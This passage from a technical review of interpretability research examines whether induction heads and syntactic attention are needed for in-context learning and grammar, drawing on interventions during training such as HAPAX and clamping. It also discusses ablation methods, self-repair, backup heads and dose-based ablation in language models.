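| | 0.5B | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| | 1B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity | 0.13B | 21.8 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
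| | 0.5B | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| | 1B | 14.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

The benchmark scores hardly differ, but they are also poor evidence about in-context learning. When Sabry and Belz cut the number of examples from three to one, the scores barely changed. The largest natural-text model, for instance, went from 24.2 to 24.3. This suggests the models were not learning much from the second and third examples.

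The function probes are more informative. The largest natural-text model scored 20.0 with ten examples and 9.8 with one. On these probes, the natural-text model clearly scored higher than the model given copying practice at 1 billion parameters, and copying practice gave no reliable benefit at the smaller sizes.

### A circuit that is present and one that the model needs

Sabry and Belz explain these results by distinguishing whether a circuit has emerged from whether it is what they call load-bearing. A circuit has emerged if the right heads show the right behaviour on a diagnostic test. It is load-bearing if the model's performance depends on it. A high prefix-matching score establishes only that the circuit has emerged. If two heads each raise the logit of "Dursley" enough on their own to make it the top prediction, both will have high scores, but the model could lose either one without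 changing its answer.

To test for dependence, they zeroed the output of each model's top 2 per cent of induction heads in every layer and reran the function probes. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. Each cell gives the percentage change in the model's own score, first without the top induction heads and then without random ones.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
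| Natural text | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| Forward | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Backward | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Mixed | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 12 cases, so every version depended on its induction heads to some extent. The damage was greatest in the natural-text model at every size. Sabry and Belz infer that natural text produces a few essential induction heads, while the snippets produce extra heads that can substitute for one another.

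The first conclusion is sound, but the second is less certain. Removing the "top 2 per cent" of heads meant removing one per layer after rounding up, or 12 of 144 heads in the smallest models and 30 of 720 in the largest. Many of the removed heads were not really induction heads. At 1 billion parameters, 12 of the 30 heads removed from the natural-text model had a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the forward-copying model. The natural-text model may have lost more accuracy simply because it lost more induction heads.

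The control also changes the comparison between models at 0.5 billion parameters. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the drop attributable to induction heads is 10.4 percentage points for natural text, 12.5 for mixed copying and 14.1 for forward copying. By that measure, two of the Bi-Induct models depended on their induction heads more than the natural-text model did. The percentages for the smallest models are too noisy to settle this comparison. Their 17 per cent gain from removing random heads is 0.9 points on a score of 5.3, about the size of the reported standard deviation.

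The distinction doesn't depend on this comparison. An experiment that promotes a circuit needs to show both that the circuit became stronger and that the model uses it, and a prefix-matching score cannot show the second.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Both experiments tried to promote induction heads, but only the smeared-key models gained in-context learning. At 1 billion parameters, the snippets failed to promote the circuit. The natural-text model had both stronger induction heads and better function-probe scores, as expected under the 2022 hypothesis. The results are puzzling only at the two smaller sizes, where the snippets produced slightly more induction activity but no reliable gain.

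The loss of natural text could hide a small benefit there. Perplexity was worse in every Bi-Induct model, and Sabry and Belz acknowledge that displaced text may account for some of their results. Two other findings support this explanation. At 1 billion parameters, forward, backward and mixed copying all lowered scores on the function probes by about five points, so the direction of copying hardly mattered. And when Sabry and Belz shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, so that they no longer demonstrated the rule, the model trained on natural text still scored about five points higher (17.4 against roughly 12). Most of that lead therefore has little to do with learning the rule from the examples, and may reflect a generally better language model.

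The choice of measure probably explains more. Sabry and Belz measured few-shot accuracy and did not report the token-loss difference, which Olsson and colleagues used. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations indicate that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads, so extra induction heads could improve the token-loss difference without changing few-shot accuracy. The Bi-Induct results are therefore weak evidence against the original claim, which was about loss.

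Model size alone is a less convincing explanation. The smallest Bi-Induct model has 12 layers, so it has many more alternative mechanisms than a one-layer model. But Xu and colleagues trained models of 2.9 and 19 billion parameters with their shifted keys and reported better performance or faster learning. Building part of the circuit into the architecture can evidently help large models too, although general performance doesn't measure in-context learning.

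Redundancy could explain why additional induction heads bring no benefit, but the ablations support this explanation only in some cases. Sabry and Belz note that they would need to track the heads through training to show that the snippets had produced backup heads early on.

The most important difference may be the baseline in each experiment. An ordinary one-layer model has no induction heads, and smeared keys allowed them to form. The natural-text models in the Bi-Induct study already had induction heads, with top scores close to 1 in the two smaller sizes, so there was little room for improvement.

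The two-layer smeared-key model is the closer parallel because its control also formed induction heads. In that experiment, smeared keys helped by making the capability appear sooner. Ordinary models with two or more layers all finished training with a token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats, regardless of when they reached it. If the smeared-key model did too, comparing finished models would have shown no benefit from smeared keys either. Sabry and Belz compared only finished models, so they could have missed a capability that appeared sooner but ended up no larger.

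## Preventing the circuit from forming

Researchers can also prevent a circuit from forming during training and see whether the capability develops without it. This tests whether the model needs the circuit to learn the capability, which no test on a finished model can show. For example, if removing the induction heads from a trained model destroys its few-shot accuracy, there may have been no other way for the model to learn from examples. But training could also have produced one of several possible mechanisms, with the rest of the model then adapting to the induction heads. If removing the heads does no damage, the model may still have needed them earlier in training to develop the mechanism it uses now.

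Taken together, the two tests distinguish four cases:

| | Removal from the finished model does damage | Removal does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Capability does not develop without the circuit | Working part | Scaffold |
| Capability develops without the circuit | One of several possible routes | By-product or spare |

The damage from removing a structure can also mislead researchers. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) points out that a structure may lose its purpose during training, as the human tailbone did during evolution, yet become so entangled with other parts that the network cannot easily recover from losing it. The paper gives this as a reason for intervening during training instead.

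### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the data-attribution study described earlier) worked with BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In the sentence "A bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another may link it to its verb, "builds". The researchers call this syntactic attention structure and wanted to know whether BERT needs it to learn grammar.

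To measure the structure, they found the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often it attended most strongly to the correct partner word. To measure grammar, they used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher score, for example "These patients do respect themselves" over "These patients do respect himself", so guessing would score 50 per cent.

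In ordinary training, the structure score jumped first, and the grammar score began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both happened while the loss fell steeply, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. One would expect this order if the structure caused the ability, but a shared cause could also produce it.

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between structure and grammar across 25 fully trained BERT models with different random seeds, so this comparison does not support the causal claim. The R² values they report (−317 for grammar and −2,821 for the loss) cannot be squared correlations, which are never negative, so the finding rests on their scatter plots. Even a true correlation of zero would not show that the structure is unnecessary, because it may only have to pass some threshold, as the researchers suggest elsewhere. Differences among models above that threshold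 would then not matter.

They then added a term to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) = max α(i → j) + max α(j → i)

L₀ is BERT's usual loss. The sum covers every pair of words that an automatic parser marked as grammatically related. α(i → j) is the attention from word i to word j, and "max" takes the highest value in any head in any layer. If the highest attention from "nests" to "ugly" is 0.6 and the highest from "ugly" to "nests" is 0.3, then γ for this pair is 0.9. A positive λ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it.

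After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the sharp rise in grammatical ability did not occur. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. This is a fair conclusion about the sharp rise, but the model still scored 67 per cent, well above guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned. Promoting the structure did not improve grammar, much as extra copying practice did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy.

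When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure only briefly, lifting the penalty at 3,000 steps, it formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss ended slightly lower. The benefit is modest, because they picked 3,000 steps for having the best test loss and the advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty stayed on, the loss went through a separate early drop at about 6,000 steps, which they attribute to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words. Lifting the penalty in the middle of this drop gave the worst models, and after long suppression the structure never showed its usual jump. A suppressed model therefore differs from an ordinary one in what it learned early in training, as well as in the missing structure.

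Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical ability might depend on some entangled factor that the same penalty affects. They expect any such factor to be closely associated with syntactic attention, because when they shifted the timing of the rise in syntactic attention, the rise in grammatical ability still followed it. One candidate is attention to nearby words. Grammatically related words are often close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, so the penalty might have harmed grammatical ability by discouraging short-range attention in general. Penalising attention to equally close but unrelated words would be a good control.

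### Holding activations fixed during training

A penalty changes what training rewards, and the model can respond in unintended ways. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more directly by setting chosen activations to chosen values at every training step while the rest of the model learned. They call this clamping, and took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of particular neurons.

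In the task, each input contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from one of the same two classes. The model has to give the matching label. The labels are random for every input, so memorising which character has which label doesn't help. A two-layer attention-only model first learned to choose between the two labels in the input, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

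Singh and colleagues then trained the model with all but one of the eight second-layer heads switched off from the start, and repeated this with each head as the one left on. Every version learned the task, though somewhat later than the full model. No particular induction head was necessary for the capability to develop, but the additional heads made learning faster.

Clamping also helped them explain why the change is so abrupt. They began with a toy model that has to learn three quantities whose product matches a target. In the simplest version, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The gradient then pushes a upwards with strength

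(1 − abc) × bc

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, this is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as large. Progress is therefore very slow when all three are learned together, until they have grown a little and it accelerates, whereas if two are already learned, the third improves smoothly from the start.

The induction circuit behaved in a similar way. Singh and colleagues supplied some of its parts ready-made and watched how the model learned the others. They identified three subcircuits:

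1. The first-layer head attends to the previous position and copies what it finds there.
2. The induction head matches its query to the right key.
3. The induction head copies the label it attends to into the output.

In a model with a single second-layer head, the phase change lasted about 200,000 training iterations. Supplying the first subcircuit shortened it to about 75,000. When only copying was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly with no phase change, and when only matching was left, the curve was close to smooth. The role of copying was unexpected because earlier research had mostly treated it as the easy part. Copying also explained some delays, since adding more labels slowed down copying but not matching. Adding more classes of character slowed down matching but not copying.

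An abrupt change during training can therefore come from several parts that improve steadily but are of little use without one another. The experiment cannot show whether in-context learning in general depends on induction, because its task, finding the matching image and copying its label, is more or less induction itself. Singh and colleagues also note that their models are small compared with those that other interpretability researchers study.

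### Suppressing induction heads in language models

Induction heads are hard to suppress in models trained on ordinary text. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) first penalised attention, as in the BERT experiment. Penalising prefix matching on the training text lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model kept copying because it had learned to read the same information from an adjacent position. They also reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, and the model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

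These failures show that a penalty on an attention pattern, like the one in the BERT study, can change the pattern without stopping the computation, because the network can perform it another way. BERT's grammar score did fall, so any alternative mechanism did not fully replace the penalized one.

The method that worked was changing how much certain tokens count in training. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) did this with the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They estimated how each attention head would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training, and used these estimates to find the tokens that most strongly engage the induction circuit, most of which were in repeated phrases. They then retrained the model with those tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times their normal value, using four seeds for each setting.

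At zero weight, induction heads hardly formed. At four times the weight, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. Zero weight also somewhat changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly selective. Wang and Murfet wanted to control the circuit, and they leave its connection to the model's behaviour for further research.

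### HAPAX

Şahin and colleagues tested that connection in a model with 1 billion parameters. Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It drops a token from the loss if that token completes a pair that has already occurred in the passage:

ignore position j if (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) = (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for some earlier position i

When "Mrs Dursley" appears for the second time in the Harry Potter passage, the prediction of "Dursley" has no effect on training. The model still reads the word and can use it as context.

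HAPAX's mask removes the reward for copying, but it also trains the model not to copy, which matters for interpreting the results. The first "Mrs Potter" is a new pair, so it stays in the loss, and the model is penalized for copying "Dursley" there. Wherever the loss still applies, if the current token has occurred before, the token that followed it then is always the wrong prediction.

The researchers trained a HAPAX model and an ordinary one on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The mask covered 31.7 per cent of them. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent at some point in training, most of them in a sudden burst. Only one head in the HAPAX model reached that score, and it did so gradually.

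A model might also copy less because it had less text to learn from. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of masked tokens in each passage, but chose them at random. After 5,000 steps, this model continued random sequences correctly 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for HAPAX. HAPAX therefore copied less because of which tokens were masked.

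### Few-shot tasks that copying cannot solve

The important test was 34 few-shot tasks that require the model to generate an answer rather than copy one from the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should produce "Cairo". The actual prompts had five examples each. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score points by repeating it. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which none of the examples had the right answer. They also repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

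| Right answer among the examples | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| Excluded | 15.1 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

The HAPAX models kept their few-shot ability. On most tasks, both kinds of model did better with five examples than with one, so they used the examples to some extent. But accuracy was low throughout, and on some tasks, such as translating Polish words, neither 1-billion-parameter model scored far above zero.

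The second row overstates HAPAX's ability. When the right answer never appears among the examples, a model that has learned not to repeat itself has an advantage unrelated to understanding the task. This is clearest in the sentiment task, where the model labels a text as positive or negative. When the right answer was allowed among the five examples, both labels usually appeared, and the larger HAPAX model scored 28.8 per cent, worse than chance. When the right answer was excluded, it scored 86.7 per cent. Removing examples of the correct label should not make the task easier unless the model was avoiding labels it had seen.

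Translation and word-form tasks give a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely repeat and the two versions produce almost the same scores. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, such as plurals and past tenses, the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model averaged 39.8 per cent and the ordinary model 30.3. On eight translation tasks, HAPAX averaged 6.1 per cent and the ordinary model 4.3. Some of this lead may also come from the ordinary model wrongly repeating an earlier answer. But HAPAX did no worse than the ordinary model, which is enough to count against the hypothesis that the ability needs the induction phase change.

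The timing also gives no sign that the phase change set off this kind of learning. In two additional pairs of training runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600 (roughly 3.4 billion tokens), inside the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. Accuracy with the right answer excluded stayed below 3 per cent until step 3,000, then rose at about the same time in the ordinary and HAPAX models. However, accuracy can hide early progress.

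### How far the result can be trusted

The main comparison rests on one random seed. The confidence intervals that Şahin and colleagues report account for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. Two additional pairs of runs with other seeds showed the same pattern, with eight and nine heads passing the 80 per cent threshold in ordinary training and one and two under HAPAX, but these runs also used different hardware and numerical precision. The random-mask control stopped at 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, so it shows why copying fell but not how losing that much training signal affects few-shot accuracy by the end of training.

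A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored near-copies, such as "National" with and without a space in front, and masked 52.5 per cent of the tokens. Copying fell by 89 per cent, but average few-shot accuracy also fell below the ordinary model's, to 10.9 per cent with the right answer allowed and 12.8 per cent with it excluded. With the right answer excluded, the two models differed significantly on 26 tasks, and Şahin and colleagues emphasise that the stricter model still did better on 16 of them.

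The averages may be lower because the looser matching in the 2022 hypothesis, in which similar tokens count as matches, contributes to few-shot learning. The stricter mask may also have removed too much useful training signal, as Şahin and colleagues warn it might. The experiment had no random-mask control at 52.5 per cent to distinguish these explanations. The translation result is evidence against the first, because translation is the textbook case for loose matching, yet the stricter model scored 7.9 per cent on it, higher than either of the others.

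HAPAX also did not remove induction entirely. The model could still continue some random sequences, and several of its heads still matched prefixes. But many of these heads no longer worked like normal induction heads. Of the ten with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues think that some prefix matching survives because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. Later heads can then pick up the information even if training doesn't reward copying. To test this, they took the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This effect is small, but it means that a slight tendency towards prefix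 matching exists before any training. Their results therefore show that few-shot learning can develop with a weak induction circuit and no phase change, but not that it can develop without any induction.

### What the token-loss difference was measuring

HAPAX models did very badly on the broader measure of in-context learning. In the two additional runs, their token-loss difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative, while that of the ordinary models levelled off at 0.42 nats. By itself, this proves little about induction heads, because HAPAX would have weakened any mechanism for predicting the tokens it never trained the model to predict. Repeated pairs become more common as a passage goes on, so the 500th token is more likely than the 50th to be one of those tokens.

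A second analysis is more useful because it also applies to the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues recalculated the token-loss difference using only passages in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's score no longer jumped suddenly and was statistically indistinguishable from that of HAPAX. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw during the phase change was therefore mostly an improvement on tokens that copying can predict.

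This supports the 2022 hypothesis by the measure that the hypothesis itself used. If most of the jump is on repeated pairs, induction heads are the obvious candidates to have caused it. The model may not have predicted all of these tokens by copying, though, since a repeated name may also be easy to guess from the topic or the grammar. The analysis also narrows the hypothesis considerably, because repeated pairs dominate the measure behind the hypothesis.

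It also helps resolve an apparent conflict with the data-attribution study, which Chen and colleagues presented as causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis. They measured in-context learning with a version of the token-loss difference, comparing the 500th token with the average of the first 50. If this difference mostly measures copying, it should rise and fall with induction heads, as HAPAX also predicts. Deleting influential training samples also only delayed the heads, which eventually became about as strong as in the untouched models. The experiment therefore didn't show how a model develops without them.

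### What a model trained differently can show

The BERT and HAPAX experiments had opposite results. BERT needed syntactic attention for its normal improvement in grammar, while language models learned the few-shot tasks that Şahin and colleagues tested without the induction phase change. These results do not conflict, because they concern different circuits in different kinds of model, but the HAPAX result is more secure. If a capability fails to develop, the intervention may have damaged something else that it depends on, such as BERT's attention to nearby words. Side effects are much less of a worry when a capability develops despite the intervention, because additional damage would make success harder. The exception is a side effect that helps on the test, such as HAPAX's tendency not to repeat labels, though the translation and word-form tasks limit that problem.

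The HAPAX result is thus good evidence against the claim that this kind of few-shot learning can develop only after an induction phase change, but much weaker evidence about what ordinary models do. It places the phase change in the bottom row of the four cases at the start of this section, but does not determine the column. An ordinary model might rely heavily on its induction heads for these tasks even though it could have learned them another way.

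There is some evidence that the two models work differently inside. When Şahin and colleagues disabled just the two strongest previous-token heads in the ordinary model, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Doing the same to the HAPAX model did less damage, which they interpret as a sign that its in-context learning is spread over more components. Function vector heads remained important under HAPAX, so the models shared at least one mechanism. But the ordinary model depended more than the HAPAX model did on part of the induction circuit, or on something else that uses the same previous-token heads. Researchers therefore have to study an ordinary model to measure how much of its in-context learning comes from its induction heads.

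## Removing attention heads from a trained model

The standard way to measure a head's contribution to a capability is to ablate the head in the trained model. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models, and considered the results by far their strongest evidence for those models. The main difficulty is that the damage from removing a head can be much smaller or much larger than the head's normal contribution.

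### What replaces the head's output

To switch off a head, researchers replace its output with a vector that carries no information about the current text. There are three common choices:

- **Zero ablation** uses a vector of zeros. This removes everything the head adds to the residual stream, including any constant amount that it adds whatever the text.
- **Mean ablation** uses the head's average output over many texts. This keeps the constant part and removes only what varies with the text.
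- **Resample ablation** uses the head's output on a different, randomly chosen text. The head really does produce such outputs, but each one carries information about the wrong text, so researchers need to average over many replacements.

None of these methods changes the weights, the activations in earlier layers, or the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Any activation in later layers can change in response.

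Pattern-preserving ablation limits how later heads can respond to the removal of a head. Researchers first run the intact model and record every head's attention pattern. They then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads' attention patterns fixed to the recorded ones. Later heads may now copy different information, but from the same positions as before.

Freezing attention during an ablation changes which heads in a circuit look important. A previous-token head matters mainly because it changes where the induction head attends. If attention is frozen, the induction head still attends to "Dursley" after researchers remove the previous-token head, so the previous-token head will look almost irrelevant. In a full ablation, where attention can shift, both heads should look important.

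Singh and colleagues removed the outputs of all the first-layer heads in their image-labelling model, but kept the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors (the content its heads copy) at their normal values. Accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. This shows that the first-layer heads affect the answer only through the second layer. They are still useful, because the induction circuit cannot work without a previous-token head in the first layer.

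### The 2022 ablations

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, removing one head at a time from snapshots taken throughout training. For each ablation, they recalculated the loss on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens. Their main results use pattern-preserving ablation.

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads. Removing an induction head also tended to push the losses on individual tokens back towards their values before the phase change. Timing alone could not provide this kind of evidence, because it cannot rule out a shared cause.

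"Almost all" is an estimate that combines separate experiments, since no ablation removed all the induction heads at once. Combining the effects is reasonable because, with frozen attention, the heads contribute additively to these models' logits. The loss isn't a simple sum of those contributions, but Olsson and colleagues judged the relationship close enough to linear.

Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, a change that would usually suggest better in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. For example, removing a head might raise the loss from 4.0 to 4.3 nats at the 50th token, but only from 3.6 to 3.7 at the 500th, where the model has more earlier text to use. The token-loss difference would then grow from 0.4 to 0.6 nats,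 although the model predicts worse at both positions. A change in this score after an ablation is therefore not always a change in the ability to use context.

### Why MLP layers weaken the conclusion

Olsson and colleagues called the same evidence "only suggestive" for models with MLP layers, where the heads' contributions are no longer additive. They give two examples of how removing a head can mislead. A head might have no meaningful role but steadily shift the input to some MLP neurons, so removing it breaks them and makes the head look too important. Or an MLP might use information from two heads but function reasonably well with either one, so removing one does little damage and makes that head look less important than it is. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no simple correction fixes both.

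The researchers found two exceptions that they could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.

They had no ablations for the full-scale models, mainly because of the cost. For a model with N parameters, the number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33 and the cost of testing each head grows as N, so

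total cost ∝ N^0.33 × N = N^1.33

Testing every head in a model with 1,000 times as many parameters therefore takes about 10,000 times as much compute. Removing a chosen group of heads from one finished model takes far less, and later researchers have done so in larger models.

### Heads that can replace one another

Singh and colleagues show that removing a single head can badly understate its importance. Their trained model had eight second-layer heads, all of which behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. They then switched off all but one of the second-layer heads. Head 3 alone reached about 98 per cent accuracy, roughly the same as the other seven together.

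Guessing between the two labels scores 50 per cent, so the circuit is responsible for about 50 points of accuracy. Head 3 accounts for 1 of those points (2 per cent) if we measure the accuracy lost by removing it, or 48 (96 per cent) if we measure what it can do alone. Neither figure is its true share, because the heads' abilities overlap.

Accuracy also hides any damage that leaves the model's top choice unchanged, so the loss is a better measure.

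The other heads compute exactly the same thing with or without Head 3, because they are in the same layer and cannot receive its output. They made up for its removal through redundancy, without adjusting. In deeper models, later components can also change what they do after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

### Self-repair

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier research had identified three "name-mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's preference as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Removing all three name-movers lowered this difference by only 11 per cent, from 2.57 to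 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Whole layers can compensate too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. The paper compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's answer when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers remove the layer and let later layers respond. In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

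McGrath and colleagues found two reasons why removing an attention layer can change the output by less than the layer's direct contribution. First, a later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, which they named the Hydra effect. Second, late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the removal. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's logit. A researcher who measured only the final change would therefore have credited the layer with about 30 per cent of its direct contribution.

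Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, rewards the network for having backups. But this model was trained without dropout and still has them, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary training text, using resample ablation on individual heads. Their definition is

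self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected and predicted better without the head.

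Part of the repair involves no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale factor S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter. The new factor S′ is then smaller, and every remaining contribution counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

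Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2 per cent rescaling hides more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that LayerNorm offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. What replaces the head's output also matters. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the scale factor shrank on 91 per cent of tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the LayerNorm scale or avoiding zero ablation.

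It is less clear how much of this applies to induction heads. Rushing and Nanda say that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired, but they describe this as anecdotal. If they are right, ablating induction heads gives more trustworthy results than ablating many other heads, although redundancy among induction heads would still be a problem.

### Finding the backups

A backup head is hard to find by removing heads one at a time, because it does little until the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate twice:

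score = effect of removing the candidate after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A head scores zero if it has no effect in either case or matters equally in both. A backup head scores highly because it matters much more once the main heads are removed.

In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also checked that the heads it selected were the ones compensating for the loss of the name-movers. They removed the name-movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90. When they froze eight random heads instead, the further drop averaged 0.27 and varied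 a lot.

The evidence outside this well-studied circuit is weaker. Across 12 test cases, including some with induction heads, the scores usually agreed with a separate measure of repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues added high-scoring heads to an incomplete induction circuit, which helped more than adding random heads. But in three of the eight, adding the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well, so the backups for induction heads may often be other induction heads. The method also requires researchers to know the main heads in advance.

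### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later components were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model, and that ablation only changes the strength of that signal. On this account, the components do not detect damage and respond to it, as the word "repair" would suggest.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Every statement had a partner with the opposite answer and nearly the same wording. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They called these the core, and set its activation to different levels, or doses:

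activation at dose λ = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's. A dose of 1 gives the neuron's normal activation on the statement. A dose of 0 gives m, which carries no information about which statement is true. A dose of −1 gives the neuron's activation on the partner.

Any replacement value v is then a dose:

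λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing the activation with the midpoint, 3, gives a dose of 0 for both statements and removes the signal. Replacing it with zero gives the true statement (Δ = −2) a dose of −3, which goes well past the value for the false statement. The false statement (Δ = 2) gets a dose of +3, so zero ablation triples the signal instead of removing it. Researchers who use zero ablation do not choose these doses, which differ from one pair of statements to the next.

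The main claim is about how a later component r responds:

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣ × λ

Eᵣ is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, ownᵣ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γᵣ is a fixed slope. For example, a component with ownᵣ = 0.2 and γᵣ = −0.6 contributes −0.4 in the intact model, 0.2 when the core's signal is gone, and 0.8 when the signal is reversed. The same rule produces all three values, even though the component appears to switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it. A true backup switch's contribution would stay flat until the core's signal became weak enough, then jump.

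Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because they oppose the core's signal, and the 16 with positive slopes relays, because they pass it on. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested it at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at the test doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range.

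This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. It does not show that the response is exactly linear, because the test doses lay between the fitted ones and another smooth curve might have predicted the responses equally well. The rule also holds only between −1 and 1. Beyond −1 the response levels off, so the rule would not predict the effect of the zero ablation in the example.

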